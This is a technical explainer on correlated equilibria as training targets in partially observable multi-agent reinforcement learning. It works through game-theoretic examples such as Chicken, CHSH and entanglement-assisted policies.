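# Correlated equilibria as a training target for multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observation

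## Games with hidden state, and two kinds of equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may share a goal, like robots clearing a warehouse together, compete, like poker players, or do some of both. Because each agent adjusts to the others while they adjust to it, researchers use equilibrium concepts from game theory to describe where learning should settle. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, in which the agents act independently and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared signal, or through a mediator who privately advises each of them, and none can gain by departing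 from the advice.

In many of these games, no agent sees everything that affects the outcome. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, mention poker, where players cannot see each other's hands, and robots with first-person cameras, whose views can be noisy or obstructed. Training, however, often runs in a simulator that stores the full state of the game. Can training bring such agents to a correlated equilibrium, and does it help to give the trainer access to information the agents cannot see, or to base the signal on it? The answers depend on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

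### Partially observable stochastic games

The standard model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG; some papers call it a partially observable Markov game. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, define it for $n$ agents as the tuple

$$\mathcal{G} = \big(H, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, \mathbb{T}, \mathbb{O}, \mu_1, \{r_i\}\big).$$

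An episode lasts $H$ steps and begins when the environment draws a state $s_1$ from the distribution $\mu_1$ over the set of states $\mathcal{S}$. At each step $h$, the environment draws one observation for every agent from the distribution $\mathbb{O}_h(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and agent $i$ sees only its own, $o_{i,h} \in \mathcal{O}_i$. All agents then choose actions simultaneously, with agent $i$ choosing from its set $\mathcal{A}_i$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)$, where $a_h$ is the joint action of all the agents, and the environment draws the next state from $\mathbb{T}_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. The full state $s_h$ contains everything about the environment that determines what happens next, including what no agent observes.

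Liu and colleagues use almost the same model, except that each agent's reward depends only on its own observation. The rewards therefore give an agent no information about the state beyond what its observations provide.

If all agents receive the same reward, the POSG is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which models pure teamwork. If there are only two agents and their rewards are opposed, the game is zero-sum. If every agent sees the state, the POSG is an ordinary Markov game.

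What an agent has to go on is its local history, the observations and actions that it has itself seen so far:

$$\tau_{i,h} = (o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,h-1}, o_{i,h}).$$

A policy maps local histories to actions, and even tiny games have a great many policies. With two possible observations, two actions and three steps, an agent can meet 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 local histories. A deterministic policy fixes one of two actions for each, so there are $2^{42}$ deterministic policies, or about four trillion.

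Policies may also use randomness, and two kinds of joint policy differ in whether the agents share it. Liu and colleagues write a policy as $\pi_i(\omega, \tau_{i,h})$, where $\omega$ is a random seed drawn once at the start of the episode. In a product policy, the seed consists of independent parts, one per agent, and each agent uses only its own part. In a correlated joint policy, the agents use the same $\omega$, so their actions may depend on one another beyond what their local histories explain. Local histories alone can make agents act alike even under a product policy, as when two agents both see rain and both take shelter.

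The value $V_i^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when all agents follow the joint policy $\pi$.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

An agent that acts on its local history can be trained on more than that history. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides cooperative multi-agent learning methods into those that centralise both training and execution, those that centralise neither, and those that centralise only training. The third type, centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), is the most common. Training typically takes place in a simulator, and the agents then act in an environment where nobody pools their information.

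A common design pairs each policy, called the actor, with a critic, a network that estimates future reward and is used only to compute the actor's updates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor draws $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ from its own observation, while the critic evaluates $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ from the state and all agents' actions. The agents no longer need the critic after training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the critic may use central information as long as the policy does not rely on it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) more broadly, to include any information or coordination during learning that the agents lack when they act. Under that definition, a coordinating signal can be part of training.

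### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Each equilibrium condition compares what agent $i$ earns by going along with the joint policy and the most it could earn by deviating while the others go along. A product policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i',$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the policies of all agents except $i$, and $\times$ means that the agent draws its actions independently of the others' seed.

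A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies the same inequality, but $\pi$ may be any joint policy, correlated or not. One can picture a mediator who offers to recommend behaviour to each agent. The deviating agent declines before seeing its recommendation and commits to some $\pi_i'$, while the other agents still follow theirs.

For a correlated equilibrium (CE) the agent may hear its recommendation first and then decide. A strategy modification $\phi_i$ is a rule that replaces what the mediator recommends to agent $i$ with something else, and $\pi$ is a correlated equilibrium if

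$$V_i^{(\phi_i \diamond \pi_i) \odot \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every modification } \phi_i.$$

The symbol $\diamond$ denotes applying the modification to the recommendation, and $\odot$ indicates that the policies still share the common seed. The modification takes the agent's own recommendation as input, without access to the seed or the other agents' recommendations. In a game with many steps, the set of possible modifications also depends on whether the agent receives its recommendations all at once or step by step.

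Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. Under a product policy, a recommendation gives an agent no information about the other agents' random draws, so an agent that hears it can do no better than one that picks its best policy without it. Therefore, if no policy beats $\pi_i$, no modification does either, and a Nash equilibrium is a CE. A CE is a CCE because no modification benefits an agent, and one permitted modification is to ignore the recommendation and always substitute the same $\pi_i'$.

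Trained policies rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, which makes it useful to measure by how much they fail. The equilibrium gap is the most that any agent could gain by an allowed deviation. For the CE, let $g_i(\phi_i)$ be what agent $i$ gains by the modification $\phi_i$, that is, the left side of the CE inequality minus the right. In the definition of Liu and Zhang, the gap is the largest such gain over all agents and modifications,

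$$\text{CE-gap}(\pi) = \max_{i,\,\phi_i} \, g_i(\phi_i),$$

and the Nash and CCE gaps use the gain from a switch to another policy $\pi_i'$ instead. A joint policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium. The gap is an average over recommendations, and averages can flatter. If one recommendation comes up once in a hundred episodes and disobedience then pays 10 more, it adds only 0.1 to the gap. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, therefore also use a stricter version that bounds the gain after each recommendation separately.

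### The game of Chicken

Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. This is about the smallest possible case, with a single step and no hidden state. The row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which both randomise. If the other driver dares with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $6(1-q) + 2q = 6 - 4q$ for swerving and $7(1-q)$ for daring. The two are equal at $q = 1/3$, so in the third equilibrium each driver dares a third of the time and they crash one time in nine. Each driver's expected payoff is 14/3, about 4.67.

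Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to swerve, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. For a driver told to swerve, the other is equally likely to have been told to dare or swerve, so obeying gives an average of $(6+2)/2 = 4$ and daring gives $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets $(6+7+2)/3 = 5$ on average, more than in the randomised Nash equilibrium.

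The advice has to be private, because if both drivers could read the mediator's whole plan, each would dare whenever the mediator advised both to swerve. A public signal can only select among the Nash equilibria, and the highest equal payoff it can give the drivers is 14/3.

The mediator can raise the average payoff above 5. Suppose it recommends "swerve, swerve" with probability $1 - 2p$ and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability $p$. A driver who hears "swerve" obeys if $6(1-2p) + 2p \ge 7(1-2p)$, which holds when $p \ge 1/4$. The average payoff is $6 - 3p$, so the best choice is $p = 1/4$, which gives 5.25. Putting any probability on the crash would lower this, so 5.25 is the highest average payoff in any symmetric CE. At $p = 1/4$, a driver who hears "swerve" expects exactly 14/3 from either obeying or daring.

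If both drivers always swerved, each would get 6, but either could then gain 1 by daring, so the equilibrium gap is 1. A training objective based only on reward would rank this outcome above every equilibrium of the game.

The idea goes back to Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), which analysed a three-action game with the payoffs of Chicken in its four corners. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, describe Aumann's device, which picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it was A, and the second only whether it was C. If both respond suitably, each gets an expected payoff of 5. The device doesn't recommend actions, but we can always relabel what a player learns as the action the player takes in response, which turns the device into the mediator with private advice.

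Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, worked with Chicken and gave correlated equilibrium a foundation that needs no mediator. If the players start from the same probabilities over everything uncertain, including one another's choices, and each then maximises expected payoff given what it knows, the joint distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The theorem depends heavily on the common starting point, which Aumann flags as an assumption.

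People in the laboratory respond to the obedience conditions, but only loosely. Forges and Ray describe an experiment with the game of Chicken in which Duffy and Feltovich found that subjects followed about 75 per cent of recommendations from a device that was a correlated equilibrium, and 53 per cent from one that was not.

Chicken cannot show how a CE differs from a CCE, because with two actions per player the two conditions coincide. Three actions suffice. Forges and Ray give this game of Moulin and Vial:

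| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top always gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom. Once Bottom is ruled out, Left is always best for the column player, and the only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), where each player gets 3. If a mediator instead draws one of the three diagonal outcomes with equal probability, both players average 4. A player who refuses the scheme in advance gets at most 8/3, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a row player who is told to play Bottom can infer that the column player will play Right, and gains 2 by switching to Top. This happens a third of the time, so the CE gap is 2/3. The CCE's extra reward depends on players committing to the scheme before they hear their recommendations.

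### Linear programs and fixed points

In a one-shot game with a finite list of actions, the obedience conditions are easy to write down. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action $a$, and $u_i$ the payoff of player $i$. The distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i}) \big[ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \big] \ge 0.$$

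The obedience inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities because the payoffs are known numbers. Together with the requirements that probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1, they form a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve in time polynomial in its size. For Chicken, the program has four unknowns and four obedience inequalities. One can also maximize a linear measure such as total payoff, which for Chicken gives the scheme with payoff 5.25.

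Nash equilibrium also requires $p$ to be a product of separate distributions, one for each player. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, and the solutions need not form a convex set. In Chicken, for example, the two outcomes where exactly one player swerves are both Nash equilibria, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a distribution that is not. Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, but his fixed-point argument does not give a fast way to find one.

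The class PPAD captures this situation. Its model problem, End-of-Line, uses a huge directed graph in which each node has at most one predecessor and one successor. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist. A short program computes the neighbours of any node, but the line may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete (both PPAD-hard and in PPAD) even for two players. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reviews this result.

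Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers payoffs between 0 and 1, where a gap of 1 is trivial to achieve. It shows that if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, then for any fixed gap below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves that gap.

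The CE's computational advantage over Nash applies to games whose actions can be listed one by one. A POSG becomes a one-shot game if each player picks a whole policy at the start, but in the toy example above each player would then have four trillion "actions". In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) studied games in which players choose from a region bounded by linear constraints instead of from a list. They proved that computing an approximate CE, written out as a mixture of polynomially many joint strategies, is PPAD-complete in these games, and so as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. The result is unconditional at exponentially fine accuracy. At coarser accuracy it depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and Deng and colleagues note that a 2026 OpenAI preprint reports a proof of that conjecture. For multi-step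 games in tree form, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) places the exact problem in PPAD. Liu and Zhang proved that in POSGs without further assumptions, even an approximate CCE is hard to compute.

### Learning from regret

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without a central solver, by playing the same one-shot game repeatedly. A player's external regret is the extra reward that the single best fixed action would have earned. Swap regret is the extra reward from choosing the best replacement for each action separately, such as daring every time the player swerved. The empirical distribution of joint actions approaches the set of CCEs if every player's average external regret goes to zero, and the set of CEs if every player's average swap regret does.

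Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave a simple rule that achieves this. Let $j$ be the action that player $i$ used last. For each alternative $k$ the player computes

$$D_t^i(j,k) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\tau \le t:\, s_\tau^i = j} \big[ u^i(k, s_\tau^{-i}) - u^i(j, s_\tau^{-i}) \big],$$

the average gain from having played $k$ on every past occasion when it played $j$. It then switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to this regret, if positive, and otherwise stays with $j$. If all players follow the rule, the frequencies of joint actions converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria.

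The link between regret and equilibrium takes one line. Let $z_t(s)$ be the fraction of periods in which the players chose the joint action $s$. Grouping the sum by joint action gives

$$D_t^i(j,k) = \sum_{s:\, s^i = j} z_t(s) \big[ u^i(k, s^{-i}) - u^i(j, s^{-i}) \big],$$

which is the obedience condition with $z_t$ in the place of $p$ and the sign reversed. No positive regret means that $z_t$ satisfies every obedience inequality.

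*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) describes Blum and Mansour's general way to turn any method with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the method for each of its $n$ actions, and copy $j$ proposes a distribution $q_j$ over actions. The player then acts according to a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p = \sum_j p_j q_j$, and credits copy $j$ with the fraction $p_j$ of the period's rewards. Acting on $p$ is equivalent to choosing copy $j$ with probability $p_j$ and following its proposal. The regret of copy $j$ therefore accounts for any gain from replacing action $j$ with another action, and the player's swap regret is at most the sum of the $n$ external regrets.

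When each action is a whole policy, running $n$ copies is infeasible. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a reduction that works even for infinite action sets, so low swap regret is attainable wherever low external regret is. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, such methods run in polynomial time in tree-form games for each fixed accuracy, but for large strategy spaces in general, a known lower bound rules out swap-regret guarantees polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy required.

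The theorem is about the whole record of play, a second limitation that directly affects training. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the players randomise independently in each period, given the history they have all observed, and that shared history correlates their actions over time. To reproduce the result afterwards, a mediator has to draw a past period at random and give each player its action from that period. Keeping only the final policies discards the correlation, and Hart and Mas-Colell state that their procedure does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium.

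### Where the signal comes from

Chicken has no hidden state, so the mediator just picks one of three outcomes at random and tells each driver which move to make. In a game with hidden state, the mediator's signal may be pure noise, depend on what the agents report, or come from a mediator who sees the full state. Forges and Ray discuss the last case under the name Bayes correlated equilibrium. In that case, an agent told to swerve may learn something about the road as well as about the other driver, and can use both when deciding whether to obey.

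Under CTDE, the signal may be available only during training. Agents that then act on local histories alone, with independent randomness, follow a product policy, whatever information their critics used. A product policy that satisfies the CE condition is a Nash equilibrium, so these agents cannot achieve the coordination that raised each player's expected payoff in Chicken from 14/3 to 5.25 unless they share a source of randomness during execution. Any method that claims to train agents towards a correlated equilibrium under partial observation therefore needs to specify who sees the signal, what information about the state it contains, and whether it remains available after training.

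## What a shared signal adds when agents see only part of the state

A signal can help agents coordinate their actions, and it can inform them about something they cannot observe. These two effects can be separated in a small game. The environment draws a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two agents who observe nothing each guess the bit, and both receive a reward of 1 if both guesses match it and 0 otherwise.

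If each agent names a bit at random on its own, both are right a quarter of the time. If both follow the same coin, they are right half the time, but they would do equally well by always naming 0. No rule that ignores the hidden bit can improve on this. Whatever the joint distribution $p$ of the two answers, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\, p(0,0) + \tfrac12\, p(1,1) \le \tfrac12.$$

A signal that reveals the bit to both agents raises the value to 1, and a signal that is right with probability $r \ge 1/2$ raises it to $r$. Revealing the bit to only one agent does not raise the value, because the other agent still has to guess.

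Agents can arrange a shared random seed before they act, for example by storing the same list of random numbers. A signal about the state must come from something that observes the state during the episode and can communicate with the agents. If the two agents have such a signal only in training, they will earn at most 1/2 when they act without it, even if they learned to copy it perfectly.

### Five classes of joint policy

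Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort joint policies by what the agents share at the moment they choose. Write $\tau_i$ for the local history of agent $i$ and $\tau$ for the histories of all agents together, leaving out the time step. The smallest class contains the factorised policies, which are the product policies of the previous section:

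$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i).$$

With shared randomness, the agents also see a random value $x$ whose distribution does not depend on their histories:

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \sum_x q(x) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid x, \tau_i).$$

Shared entanglement replaces the random value with a quantum system. Each agent holds one part of the system, chooses a measurement according to its local history, and acts on the outcome. The joint policy is then

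$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \operatorname{tr}\Big(\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)\Big).$$

Here the matrix $\rho$ is the state of the whole system. The matrices $M_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$, one per action, describe agent $i$'s measurement. They are positive semidefinite and add up to the identity matrix, so the formula yields probabilities. The parts are entangled if $\rho$ is not a mixture of states in which each part has its own state.

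A property, and not a formula, defines the non-signalling policies. For two agents, the distribution of agent 2's action must not depend on agent 1's history,

$$\sum_{a_1} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid \tau_1, \tau_2) = \sum_{a_1} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid \tau_1', \tau_2),$$

and the same must hold with the roles reversed. With more agents, the condition applies to every division into two groups. It captures what it means not to communicate, since no group can learn anything about the others' histories from its own actions. The largest class is unrestricted, and the joint action may depend on all histories in any way.

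Each class strictly contains the one before it. Shared randomness lets two agents always produce matching random bits, which no factorised policy can do. An unrestricted policy can have one agent name a bit that only its partner has observed, which violates the non-signalling condition. Separating the classes in between takes a more carefully designed game, described below.

Any joint policy at all has the form

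$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \sum_x q(x \mid \tau) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid x_i, \tau_i).$$

A coordinator draws a list of advice $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ from $q$, and each agent chooses its action from its own advice and its own history. Every policy $\pi$ can be written this way, because the coordinator can set $q = \pi$ and advise each agent which action to take, and each agent can follow that advice. The classes differ in the kind of $q$ they permit.

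| Class | Permitted $q(x \mid \tau)$ | What the agents need when they act |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | Constant, so the advice is empty | Nothing shared |
| Shared randomness | Any $q(x)$ that ignores the histories | A common random seed |
| Shared entanglement | $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(x_i \mid \tau_i)\big)$ | Parts of an entangled system |
| Non-signalling | Each group's advice depends only on that group's histories | In general, no known means short of communication |
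| Unrestricted | Any | Communication, or a coordinator who sees all histories |

None of these distributions depends on the state. Even an unrestricted policy only pools what the agents have observed, so all five classes have a best value of 1/2 in the hidden-bit game. A signal that reveals the bit must be drawn from some $q(x \mid \tau, s)$, which lies outside the hierarchy.

The hierarchy also leaves out incentives. Shared randomness can produce the same joint policies whether every agent sees all of $x$ or only its own part $x_i$, but the choice strongly affects whether self-interested agents will follow those policies, as the private advice in Chicken showed.

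### Why a team with unlimited memory gains nothing from a seed

In a Dec-POMDP, where all agents receive the same reward, a shared random seed cannot raise the best attainable value. Suppose that the seed $\omega$ is independent of everything the environment draws, and that the agents remember their whole local histories. Take any policy $\pi$ that uses the seed. For each particular value of $\omega$, the agents follow some product policy $\pi^{\omega}$, and the environment behaves exactly as it would without the seed. The value of $\pi$ is therefore an average:

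$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{\omega} q(\omega)\, V^{\pi^{\omega}} \le \max_{\omega} V^{\pi^{\omega}}.$$

An average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it, so some $\pi^{\omega}$ does at least as well as $\pi$. The agents can agree on that policy beforehand and do without the seed.

The same reasoning applies to each agent's private randomness, so some deterministic product policy is at least as good as any joint policy that uses a seed. The argument also covers a device that sends a fresh random number at every time step if $\omega$ is the whole sequence, because each agent can tell from the length of its history which entry applies.

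When all agents share the same reward, an optimal product policy is a Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one agent would raise the team's value above its maximum. It is also a correlated equilibrium, with an equilibrium gap of zero. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. If two agents receive 2 when both choose B, 1 when both choose A, and 0 otherwise, then both choosing A is an equilibrium that earns half the attainable reward. A small equilibrium gap is therefore weak evidence that agents with a shared reward perform well.

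### Conflicting interests, adversaries and short memories

The proof assumes that the agents maximise a single reward, that the environment does not respond to their choice of policy, and that they have enough memory to carry out every $\pi^{\omega}$. If any one of these assumptions fails, a seed can help.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door. A robot that goes through alone gets 1, a robot that waits gets 0, and if both go they collide and get −1 each. As in Chicken, both robots randomise in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium. Each goes with probability 1/2 and has an expected reward of 0. If both can see a coin, and one goes on heads and the other on tails, each has an expected reward of 1/2. Neither gains by disobeying the coin, since the robot due to go would get 0 instead of 1 by waiting, and the other would get −1 instead of 0 by going. The sum of the two rewards is no higher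 than if the same robot always went first, as the no-gain argument implies. But the coin splits that sum equally in expectation, which no deterministic agreement can do.

An opponent gives the team a different reason to use the seed. Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails while an adversary tries to guess their choice. The team wins if the teammates agree and the adversary guesses wrong. If the teammates choose heads independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the team wins with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ against a guess of heads and $p_1 p_2$ against a guess of tails. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. With a shared coin that the adversary cannot see, the team wins half the time against either guess. Fixing the coin's value in advance would remove this advantage, because an adversary who knew the policy would always guess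 right. The team also loses the advantage if the adversary can see the coin, because the teammates act independently once its value is known.

Memory limits were the original reason for studying seeds in Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, represent each agent as a finite-state controller. This is a small machine with a fixed set of internal nodes, in which the current node determines the probabilities of actions and the next observation determines the move to a new node. To these controllers they add a correlation device, a further machine with nodes $Q_c$ and random transitions $\psi_c : Q_c \to \Delta Q_c$. The device makes a transition at every step, and all agents observe its current node. It runs independently of the environment and so carries no information about the state or about anyone's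 observations. Each agent then acts and moves according to

$$P(a_i, q_i' \mid q_c, q_i, o_i),$$

where $q_c$ is the device's node, $q_i$ the agent's own node, and $q_i'$ the node it moves to.

Their example has two states and two agents who always receive the same observation, so neither can tell the states apart. If both choose A in the first state, they earn $R$ and move to the second. If both choose B in the second state, they earn $R$ and return to the first. Any other combination of actions gives them $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged. With discount factor $\beta$, the values are as follows.

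| Policy | Average reward per step | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, each agent randomises independently | $-R/2$ | $-R/(2(1-\beta))$ |
| No memory, a shared coin selects AA or BB | $0$ | $0$ |
| Two memory nodes each, no coin, start in the first state | $R$ | $R/(1-\beta)$ |

Independent agents choose the right pair a quarter of the time, and agents with a shared coin do so half the time. No independent policy without memory does better from both starting states than the one in the first row, so the coin's advantage grows without limit as $R$ increases. The no-gain argument does not apply because fixing the sequence of coin tosses would leave a policy such as "A, B, B, A, ...", which an agent without memory cannot follow. With two nodes, each agent can alternate between A and B, which beats the coin.

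Bernstein and colleagues proved that memory can always replace the device in this way. For any starting state and any controllers with a correlation device, there are finite controllers without one that do at least as well. The proof treats the device's output as one infinite sequence and, like the no-gain argument, relies on finding a sequence at least as good as the average. This case is harder because a finite machine has to reproduce that sequence. With discounting, rewards at distant steps count for almost nothing, so a good sequence can be cut off after enough steps and continued in a repeating pattern with hardly any loss. Each agent's controller can then generate the pattern itself. Bernstein and colleagues leave open how much extra memory this takes in general.

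Experiments show the same trade-off, with a complication. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2012), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, added a two-node device to controllers of various sizes in three small tasks. They compared their nonlinear optimiser with the bounded policy iteration of Bernstein et al. (2005). In a task where two robots collect cans, the device raised the value of small controllers under both methods and mattered less as the controllers grew. In a task where two agents must decide which of two doors hides a tiger, it greatly raised the value that the nonlinear optimiser reached.

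However, the third task, in which two agents share a broadcast channel, shows that a higher reward with a shared signal does not prove that the task requires one. With one node per agent, the device raised the older algorithm's average value from 4.7 to 6.3, but the nonlinear optimiser reached 9.1 at every size, with or without the device. The device had helped a weak optimiser find a better solution, but a stronger one did not need it. With three nodes, the device lowered the older algorithm's average from 8.6 to 7.8. It also roughly doubled or tripled the nonlinear optimiser's running time.

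### The CHSH game

The game that separates the middle classes of the hierarchy comes from physics, where it bears the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two agents each receive a random bit, $x$ for the first and $y$ for the second, and each answers with a bit, $a$ or $b$, without communicating. They win together if

$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y,$$

that is, if their answers differ when both received 1 and agree in the other three cases.

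By the no-gain argument, it is enough to check deterministic policies to find the best value with shared randomness. Let the first agent answer $a_0$ or $a_1$ depending on its bit, and the second $b_0$ or $b_1$. To win in every case they would need

$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1.$$

Adding all four equations modulo 2 gives 0 on the left, because every term appears twice, and 1 on the right. So at least one equation fails, and the agents win at most three times in four. They reach this bound by always answering 0.

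Agents can do better if they share two particles in a Bell state, a standard entangled state. Each agent measures its particle at a chosen angle, and the two outcomes agree with probability $\cos^2 d$, where $d$ is the difference between the angles. The first agent measures at angle 0 if it received 0 and at $\pi/4$ if it received 1. The second agent uses $\pi/8$ for 0 and $-\pi/8$ for 1. In the three cases that require agreement, the angles differ by $\pi/8$, so the outcomes agree with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$. In the fourth case, which requires disagreement, the angles differ by $3\pi/8$, so the outcomes disagree with probability $1 - \cos^2(3\pi/8) = \cos^2(\pi/8)$. The agents therefore win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, about 0.854, whatever bits they receive. This is the highest probability that entanglement allows, a limit known as the Tsirelson bound.

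No message passes between the agents, and each one's answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever its partner received. A policy that picks each of the two winning pairs of answers with probability 1/2 also meets this condition, and it wins every time, so the ban on signalling alone does not limit the agents to a win probability of 0.854. No known physical resource lets separated agents carry out this policy, but a coordinator who receives both bits can do so easily.

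### Training agents to use entanglement

Gardiner and colleagues trained policies to use entanglement from experience alone. Their networks output arbitrary complex matrices, and a layer called QuantumSoftmax turns these into a valid measurement. The layer makes each matrix Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose), takes its exponential, and rescales the results so they sum to the identity. Every step is differentiable, so gradient methods can train the measurement.

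They tested the method on four single-round games, starting from 30 random initialisations in each and scoring each run by the best policy it reached. The games were CHSH, the three-player Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger (GHZ) game, which entangled players can win every time, and two rendezvous games, in which two players start at random points on a graph and try to meet after one move. With a bonus for random behaviour, every run beat the best classical policy, though in the last game the worst run fell well short of the quantum limit. At least one run in each game failed to beat the best classical policy without the bonus.

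| Game | Best classical win rate | Upper limit with entanglement | Share of the possible gain in the worst run, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.75 | 0.854 | 99.9% |
| GHZ | 0.75 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Rendezvous, first graph | 0.625 | 0.645 | 84.3% |
| Rendezvous, cube | 0.3125 | 0.3225 | 40.9% |

The bonus probably helps because a deterministic policy is always among the best classical ones, and training can get stuck there.

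In the sequential task, two routers each receive a customer at every step and send it to one of two servers. Each router sees how long its own customer will take but not the other router's. Idle servers work on a background task and become more efficient at it the longer they go uninterrupted. The routers try to maximize background work while keeping customers' waiting times below a limit. At most levels of background work, the trained entangled policies had shorter waits than the theoretical best for routers that share only randomness. However, the routers keep no record of past observations, so the result does not show what entanglement would add for agents with memory.

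The entanglement must be available when the agents act, whereas the critic is used only in training. Each agent would need either a stock of particles prepared in advance or a steady supply through an optical fibre, and would use up one part of an entangled state with every joint decision. The experiments simulated the quantum systems on ordinary computers.

Dahia and Szabo (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that Gardiner and colleagues' coordinator is a model the agents share at runtime, which would make them only partly decentralised. The objection applies to the simulation but not to the policy class, because each measurement in the formula for $q$ depends only on the local history of the agent that performs it. Separated agents holding the right particles could therefore sample the advice without a central model.

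Dahia and Szabo compared classical agents with agents that each had a small quantum circuit, either entangled with the others or not. In the CHSH game, the entangled agents' win rate approached 0.854. The unentangled agents did no better than the classical ones, which stayed at or below 0.75, so the gain came from the entanglement rather than the circuits themselves.

Entanglement did not help in the other two tasks. In CoinGame, a grid game with partly conflicting interests, no entangled version matched the classical agents. In a cooperative navigation task, unentangled circuits reached the goal in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with about 40 per cent for classical agents, while the entangled versions largely failed. Each agent in the navigation task observes the positions of all agents and of the goal. When everyone on a team sees the whole state, each agent can work out its part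 of the best joint action alone, so even unrestricted communication adds nothing. Entanglement therefore could not improve the agents' coordination, and it only made learning harder.

### A mediator who knows the state

The classes so far describe what agents can do together, which is all that matters in a team. Self-interested agents also need a reason to follow a mediator's advice. If the advice depends on the state, it reveals something about the state, and an agent can use that information to find a profitable deviation.

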